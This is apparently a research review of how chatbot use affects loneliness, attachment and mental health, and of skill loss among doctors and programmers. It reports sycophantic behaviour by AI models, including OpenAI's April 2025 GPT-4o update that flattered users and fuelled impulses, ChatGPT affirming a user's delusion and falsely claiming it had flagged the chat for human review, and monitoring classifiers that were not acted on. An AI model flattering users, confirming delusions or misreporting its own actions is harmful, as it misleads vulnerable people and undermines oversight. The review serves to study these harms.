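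People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than a main outcome. They found no significant difference in the time people spent with others.

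The sycophantic group also came closer to treating the chatbot and their friends and family as equal sources of personal advice, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's. This shift appeared early and lasted through all three weeks, so it looks more like a quick change than a slow accumulation.

Sycophantic chatbots also made people feel more understood, and that feeling grew over the three weeks. Kirk and colleagues found that it faded, even among people who talked to warm versions. The two teams asked different questions, and half of the British participants debated policy while all the American ones sought advice. The disagreement matters because a growing sense of being understood could plausibly build reliance, while a fading one would tend to limit it.

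In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, for three exchanges each. The sycophantic version was the one 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A preference formed after three exchanges may not last, since the British participants also liked the warm chatbot best at the start.

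### Heavy use as cause or symptom

In both trials, the researchers scheduled the conversations. Outside a trial, people decide how long to talk, and concern is greatest about the heaviest users.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. In the updated version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures.

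The second result does not establish a dose-response relationship for minutes of use per day, because the researchers did not assign the minutes and a lonely person has more reason to talk to a chatbot. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* quotes Fang herself asking about the direction of causation.

Statistical adjustment helps only in part. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each participant was at the start, which accounts for people who arrived lonely but not for someone whose life gets worse in the second week and who then turns to the chatbot. Participants also averaged only a little over five minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, so the data don't cover someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

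Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use affect each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict lower scores. The analyses were exploratory, and the researchers urge caution.

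PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that people who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. So distress does not always lead people to use chatbots more, though surveys four months apart could easily miss a few weeks of heavy use.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbot most intensively at the start tended to still do so at the end, and had come to use it more for companionship. Those who kept up intense use reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of this link.

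That pattern is consistent with a slow harm, but the evidence for it is thin. Almost two thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey. That survey also measured in-person contact at the same time as the later chatbot use that was supposed to explain it, so the results would look the same if people had lost contact with friends for other reasons and then turned to the chatbot.

### Taking the assistant away

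Researchers can test whether chatbot use itself does harm by randomizing it. They can't realistically assign people to years of heavy use, but they can pay existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They enforced this by blocking more than thirty assistants.

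Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among participants who gave up AI for two weeks than among the one-day group. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported, and their time spent socializing grew relative to the one-day group's over the two weeks. They worked about as much as before, and their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

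About 84 percent of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to an assistant. An assistant may therefore reduce people's contact with others even when they don't use it for company, simply because it is a convenient place to ask questions.

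This also helps explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy did not affect time spent with others. They compared two groups that both used a chatbot. If all assistants displace some conversation with people, whether or not they are sycophantic, comparing two kinds of assistant would not reveal it. A rule about how chatbots talk would not prevent it either, because the effect would come from using them at all.

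Zhao and colleagues found almost no relationship between people's daily minutes of use and how much their loneliness fell when they stopped. This is surprising, because the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping if minutes per day caused loneliness. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, so duration may matter more than daily time. The result for heavy users also gives some support to the idea that heavy use is partly a symptom of loneliness.

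That evidence is suggestive at best. Participants reported their own minutes of use and the age of their accounts. All of them were regular users, so the comparison left out occasional ChatGPT users. People who signed up early may also differ from recent users in ways unrelated to years of exposure.

The trial has other limits. Participants knew they had given up AI, so they may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see friends. All had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend most on an assistant. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, but only 442 of the 625 answered that survey. Among those who shared their usage records, the groups did not differ significantly in time spent on ChatGPT, so continued abstinence is not an obvious explanation for the lasting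 effect.

### The comparison group matters

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot does not have one fixed effect, because any measured effect depends on what people would have done otherwise. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, satisfaction with social life was 0.19 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Flattery could have made people less satisfied, or neutral advice could have made them more satisfied. The trial cannot show which, because the group without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction.

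In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but the researchers did not randomly assign these perceptions, so they may not have caused the difference.

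That trial was too small to settle the question. Comparing two groups once, at the end of a study, takes about 390 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 1,570 per group for a difference of 0.10. With 183 people in total, such a comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.41 or more, a threshold larger than any effect on loneliness or social satisfaction in the trials here. Measuring the same people repeatedly reduces the number needed, which is how larger trials detected smaller effects.

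Some comparisons favor the chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among students at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but significantly faster among students with the app. This result supports designing chatbots for well-being, but it provides little evidence about general assistants.

Human company may relieve loneliness better than a chatbot does. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. A chatbot can thus help someone who would otherwise have nobody to talk to, but leave people worse off if they use it instead of calling a friend.

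### Dose, duration and threshold

The trials differ in which parts of the dose the researchers controlled.

| Trial | Intensity | Frequency | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomized: five levels of warmth | Fixed: 5–10 minutes every weekday | Fixed: four weeks, plus a separate one-session arm |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Randomized: three styles of response | Fixed: four sessions a week | Fixed: three weeks |
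| Fang and colleagues | Randomized: text or voice, and topic | Chosen by each participant | Fixed: four weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomized: chatbot or word games | Fixed: at least 10 minutes a day | Fixed: three weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not varied | Randomized: usual use or none | Two weeks without AI; years of past use observed only |

Intensity is better understood than frequency or duration. Warmth and sycophancy can each change how people feel about a chatbot within weeks, and for warmth the strongest response comes at a moderate level. The evidence on frequency is weaker because none of these trials assigned people to different amounts of daily use, such as 10, 30 and 120 minutes. Duration is the least understood, because the longest of the five trials in the table ran for four weeks and the studies that lasted a year were not randomized.

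Total exposure was also low. A schedule of 20 conversations of five to ten minutes takes less than three and a half hours, and the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about two and a half hours. Someone who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day, the minimum for joining the deactivation trial, reaches three and a half hours in two weeks and about 90 hours in a year. Toxicologists usually give animals more of a chemical than people are likely to encounter, then estimate the effects of smaller doses. Chatbot researchers would have to estimate the effects of years of use from a few hours of it, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off.

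Nobody has found a threshold for harm. Researchers would need to test several doses, including zero, and agree on an adverse outcome. Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of chatbot warmth, but the coldest version was not a zero dose, and separation distress rose among its users too. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt more negative about it afterward, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

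A third of the people in the four-week arm had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. Like background exposure to a pollutant, this earlier use may have put a few people close to their own threshold for harm before the trial began.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little scientific evidence of a population-wide causal link between design features and emotional or relational harm. That is a fair reading if "harm" means lasting damage to health. But the trials do show that design affects attachment and, more tentatively, satisfaction with other people. It is unknown whether these changes lead to lasting damage.

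### What "small" means

The effects in these trials are small for an individual. With a gap of 0.20 standard deviations, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Nobody could notice such a difference in their own life or trace it to a chatbot.

A small shift in average loneliness can matter across a population, as a small shift in IQ does with lead exposure. Suppose that loneliness is normally distributed and that the loneliest 5 percent of users, or 50,000 per million, count as severely lonely. If giving up AI lowered everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, as in the deactivation trial, the number of severely lonely users would fall by almost a fifth, to about 40,500 per million, although no one would feel much different.

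This calculation extrapolates from 625 paid volunteers to everyone else, and it leaves out the benefits people would lose by giving up their assistants. It also assumes that the effect is the same for all users. Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for that assumption for sycophancy, whose effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. But for warmth, the dependency profile in the British trial suggests that some people become attached while most do not. If the harm does fall on a minority, it would be more useful to know how many users show signs of serious trouble, which only a company with access to millions of conversations can estimate.

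## ChatGPT: small weekly rates among hundreds of millions of users

Trials with a few thousand volunteers are too small to study harms that affect one person in a thousand. AI companies can look for such harms in the conversations of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published estimates. OpenAI published its estimates six months after its tests failed to catch a change in ChatGPT's behavior that became obvious within days of release.

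### An update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

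The problem came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes this signal, combined with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

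An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and users' ratings have 20 percent, the candid reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60 and 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

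Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Engineers who judge changes one at a time can miss a bad combination, just as regulators who assess chemicals one at a time can miss a harmful mixture. OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but not for sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

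Reviewers who checked answers one at a time would probably have approved the update too. If someone says they want to quit their job and the chatbot encourages them, a reviewer can't tell from that reply whether it would encourage anyone to do anything. A tester has to compare many replies, for example by describing the same quarrel from each person's side and checking whether the chatbot agrees with both.

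The user trial had a different weakness, because it measured what people liked at the time. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behavior even when the user trials look good.

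### What the weekly rates measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these rates into numbers of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
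|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total number of people.

To estimate these rates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of each problem, and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. A detection system then flagged conversations that matched. When a condition is rare, even a good detector makes many mistakes. Suppose that 700 users in every million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake,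 for a measured rate of 0.16 percent, more than double the true one. A detector that missed most real cases would make the rate too low.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. But its announcement does not give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate a range for the 0.07 percent estimate. The definitions are also debatable. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

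Even accurate rates would not show that ChatGPT caused harm. Platformer notes that about one in eight Americans between 18 and 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT could not develop without ChatGPT, but the rate doesn't show whether the attachment is harmful.

A weekly rate also can't show whether harm is building up in anyone. If the same 0.15 percent of a fixed group of 800 million users show signs of attachment every week, the problem affects 1.2 million people for the whole year. If different users show them each week, it affects 7.8 percent of the group, or about 62 million people, for one week each. The published rate would be identical, although the first case looks like chronic harm and the second like a passing phase.

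The rate can also fall without anyone getting better. If ChatGPT gained 100 million users who showed no signs of attachment, the rate would drop from 0.15 to 0.13 percent while the same 1.2 million people remained attached.

### Three weeks in one conversation

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, had no history of mental illness when he became absorbed in a conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025. Over about three weeks and 300 hours, he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He averaged about 14 hours a day, and his total was more than 85 times what the volunteers in the four-week British trial received.

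Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on them. These programs label messages for particular traits, and OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released them in March 2025 for research on emotional well-being. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages. More than 90 percent affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Futurism.

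These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. A chatbot helping someone with a spreadsheet might also agree with almost everything they say, so a company would need to know how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations before it could set a threshold for alerts. Still, the classifiers existed while Brooks was becoming deluded, and OpenAI had not committed to using them. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

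Gemini, Google's chatbot, helped Brooks break free. In the *New York Times* account that Longreads excerpts, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman explain that Gemini received the whole fantastical story in its first message, while ChatGPT had helped to construct it over many prompts. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that the order of exchanges matters. It also suggests an inexpensive safeguard. A company could periodically give a summary of a long conversation to a model that has taken no part in it.

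The other safeguards failed as well. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT told Brooks it had marked the conversation for human review, although it cannot do this. Brooks then wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support team, which sent generic replies, including one explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

This single, extreme case cannot show how often such episodes happen or how many hours of use are dangerous. But it does show that a delusion can grow over weeks in someone with no known history of mental illness while nobody acts on measurable warning signs in the conversation.

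### Safeguards for long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so earlier agreement makes further agreement more likely.

In September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which follows safety rules more consistently. By late October it had added reminders to take breaks and a retrained version of GPT-5. In tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97 percent, and the previous version did in 50 percent. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

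OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It is unclear from the announcement whether that figure applies to whole conversations or to single replies. If each reply had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64 percent chance of at least one failure. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

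Outside researchers have begun to test for drift too. Researchers in New York and London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost never test the apps people use. They usually send prompts straight to the underlying model, which may behave differently. Its test conversations were 20 turns long, a tiny fraction of the length of Brooks's.

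OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 27, 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. The company said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user seemed to need support. A California court had recently combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, and OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerged.

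In May, OpenAI introduced a safeguard that works across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to write short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time when a later request raises a serious safety concern. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others.

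This is the closest OpenAI has come to regulating a history of use instead of a single reply. But the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which OpenAI describes as acute scenarios. Someone like Brooks, whose delusions threatened nobody directly, might never trigger one, nor might a user who is slowly becoming dependent. Platformer had hoped that OpenAI would publish new rates within a year so the public could see whether its changes had reduced the harm, but the February and May updates contain no new rates.

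### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that an assistant might distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgments or make their decisions. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic.

One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as coding help. A stronger model then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. Another step grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so no researcher had to read anyone's chats.

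| What the assistant may distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm (moderate and severe cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Moral judgments, when the user hands them over | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions, when the user hands over many decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The first rate, 0.076 percent, is very close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent for psychosis and mania, but the two are not comparable because OpenAI counted users in a week and Anthropic counted conversations. One person may have many conversations in a week. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be about 76,000.

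The severe rates depend heavily on how the rating model separates moderate from severe conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale, that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. About 1 conversation in 245 had moderate potential for distorted beliefs. If the model wrongly rated a tenth of such conversations as severe, they would make up about half of the severe total. The model could also rate severe conversations too low. The measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice often don't return to report it.

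Conversations that risked distorting beliefs mostly escalated as the user sought validation, received it and built on it, as in Brooks's transcripts. Conversations about moral judgments and actions were mostly stable. The users were rarely passive, and many asked outright for verdicts or scripts.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They rated conversations less positively than average when they had acted on the assistant's advice and shown regret, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Relying on user ratings to find this harm would therefore miss the most deceived users, and a company that trained on those ratings would repeat OpenAI's mistake of April 2025. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's own reward models, which neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged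 disempowering replies.

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users or in the kinds of people who leave ratings.

Like the analysis behind OpenAI's rates, this study could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. Anthropic says its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

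### Monitoring as a policy tool

A single warning sign makes a poor monitoring trigger, as companion chatbots show. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. Five people labeled each conversation for 14 behaviors associated with overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgment, and for visible harm to the user or their relationships. At least one of the behaviors appeared in 63.2 percent of conversations, though in only 9.8 percent of users' turns, while harm appeared in 10.5 percent of conversations.

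An alarm triggered by the first sign of overreliance would thus flag 72 of the 114 conversations, at most 12 of which involved visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should respond in stages to patterns that recur and compound. Freely available models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviors satisfactorily, so choosing the trigger is a bigger obstacle than the technology. The data provide little evidence about slow build-up, though, because half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had chat histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

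The number of people flagged also limits how a company can respond. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of 900 million weekly users, it would flag 900,000 people a week. Reviewing each case for ten minutes would require 3,750 full-time staff. Most flags would therefore have to trigger a mild automatic response, such as a break reminder or a switch to a more cautious model, with human review only for the most serious cases.

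A regulator could set a trigger for the company instead of for each user. The EPA does this for lead in water, where a utility has to respond when too many sampled taps exceed the action level. An AI company might have to investigate whenever its weekly rate of emotional attachment rose by a set amount. Companies would need to keep the measurement consistent, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Running the old and new detectors on the same sample would solve much of that problem. A rise should lead to an investigation and not directly to a penalty, because it can have innocent causes, as Anthropic's trend shows.

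At present, only the companies see the data. OpenAI chose its categories, its detector and its publication date, and nobody outside could check the results. Sharma and colleagues published the prompts they used to rate conversations, so other companies could rate their own users' conversations the same way, and a regulator could require them to. Donated transcripts offer outsiders a partial alternative. Brooks gave Adler his, and in the survey that Nguyen and colleagues drew their data from, more than half of the 303 companion users agreed to share theirs. But people who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who don't.

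Monitoring also has an inherent limit. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues point out in *JMIR Mental Health* that a person can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep or withdrawal from other people without any overtly unsafe reply. A company can see that someone is chatting at four in the morning, but it can't see that they have stopped calling their friends.

Loss of privacy is the most serious drawback of tracking individual users. Anthropic's method protects users by discarding their identities, and Anthropic keeps conversations for only a limited period. To detect harm building up in one person, a company would have to link that person's most intimate conversations over months. It could reduce the intrusion by storing a running score for each account and deleting the text, much as a noise meter records a worker's dose without recording what anyone said. Nguyen and colleagues ran their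 models on their own machines, so no outside company received the conversations. But even a score would be a record of someone's mental state, and it could help them only if it identified them.

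## Skill loss among doctors and programmers who work with AI

Lost professional skill is easier to measure than the emotional harms that chatbot trials look for, because a hospital can count how often its doctors find precancerous growths. In one respect it is harder to regulate than pesticide residue, which does nothing for the person who eats it. Using an AI tool may help a doctor's patients today while weakening the doctor's ability to help them without it.

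*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, losing an ability, from never-skilling, failing to develop one because AI did the work that would have taught it. Researchers have looked for deskilling mainly among doctors who perform colonoscopies, and for never-skilling among students and programmers.

### What AI adds to a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Detection software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates protect their patients better against bowel cancer.

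The software raises this rate in most trials. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials in which detection rose by a fifth and doctors missed 55 percent fewer adenomas. The US veterans' health system gave the software to 42 randomly selected facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The detection rate at those facilities rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent, while the rate at 97 other facilities fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent.

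The benefit of AI-assisted colonoscopy is uneven. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* found no gain among highly experienced German doctors. In Taiwan, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found a significant gain only in an exploratory subgroup, and that gain came from tiny adenomas. No randomized trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancer or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

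### Four clinics in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who get used to AI assistance find fewer adenomas without it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021, then used it or not depending on the appointment date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with AI, to give doctors time to learn the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

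| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors.

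The study had no comparison group of clinics without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that a heavier workload might be responsible. But if these patients replaced people who would have come for screening, the doctors may not have been busier overall. A change in the mix of patients is at least as plausible an explanation, because people from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas.

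Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The detection rate with AI switched on is another reason for caution. In an earlier randomized trial, the same software raised detection by about 20 percent, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4 to about 34 percent, but they reached only 25.3 percent. The data don't show whether something such as a change of patients lowered detection in every procedure, or whether the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software could not make up the difference.

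If deskilling is real, some of the evidence overstates the software's benefit. In the Polish clinics, AI appears to add 2.9 points compared with unaided procedures in the same months, but detection with AI is 3.1 points lower than in the months before the clinics adopted it. A randomized trial that starts after doctors have grown used to the software can measure only the first difference. The veterans' study largely avoids this problem because its control facilities did not receive the software. Its 54.9 percent figure also covers every colonoscopy at the adopting facilities, including any done without AI, so it already reflects any early loss of skill.

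### Attempts to find the same effect

The main follow-up came from Norway in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of the AI software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

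| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while the software was on. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss, since neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Such a recovery would be of little use to a hospital that keeps the software, since its doctors would work unaided only when the system was down.

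The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. The less experienced doctors performed their final procedures an average of about two years after joining the study, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a decline.

A Japanese study resembled the Polish one more closely because endoscopies with and without AI took place during the same period. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one center that installed the software in half its endoscopy rooms for three years. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. But the study was not randomized, and three years is again long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

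So far, one study has found deskilling, though its result has other credible explanations. Two other studies did not find deskilling but could have missed it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work periods with and without AI in a random order.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The Polish doctors had mastered their skill long before AI arrived, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people who were learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python code every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks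 as fast as they could, and then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15 percent of the marks. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, all 26 AI users completed both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

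The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for AI users. Shen and Tamkin think the first group learned by fixing these errors on their own. If so, the assistant did harm by saving people from getting stuck, which is what they want from it.

The average also hides a sharp split among the AI users. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of these users by how they had used the assistant.

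| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
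| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who left the work or the debugging to the assistant averaged about 33 percent. The 12 who asked it about concepts or for explanations averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as programmers without AI. Total time with the assistant would be a poor measure of harmful exposure here, because what people asked for mattered more.

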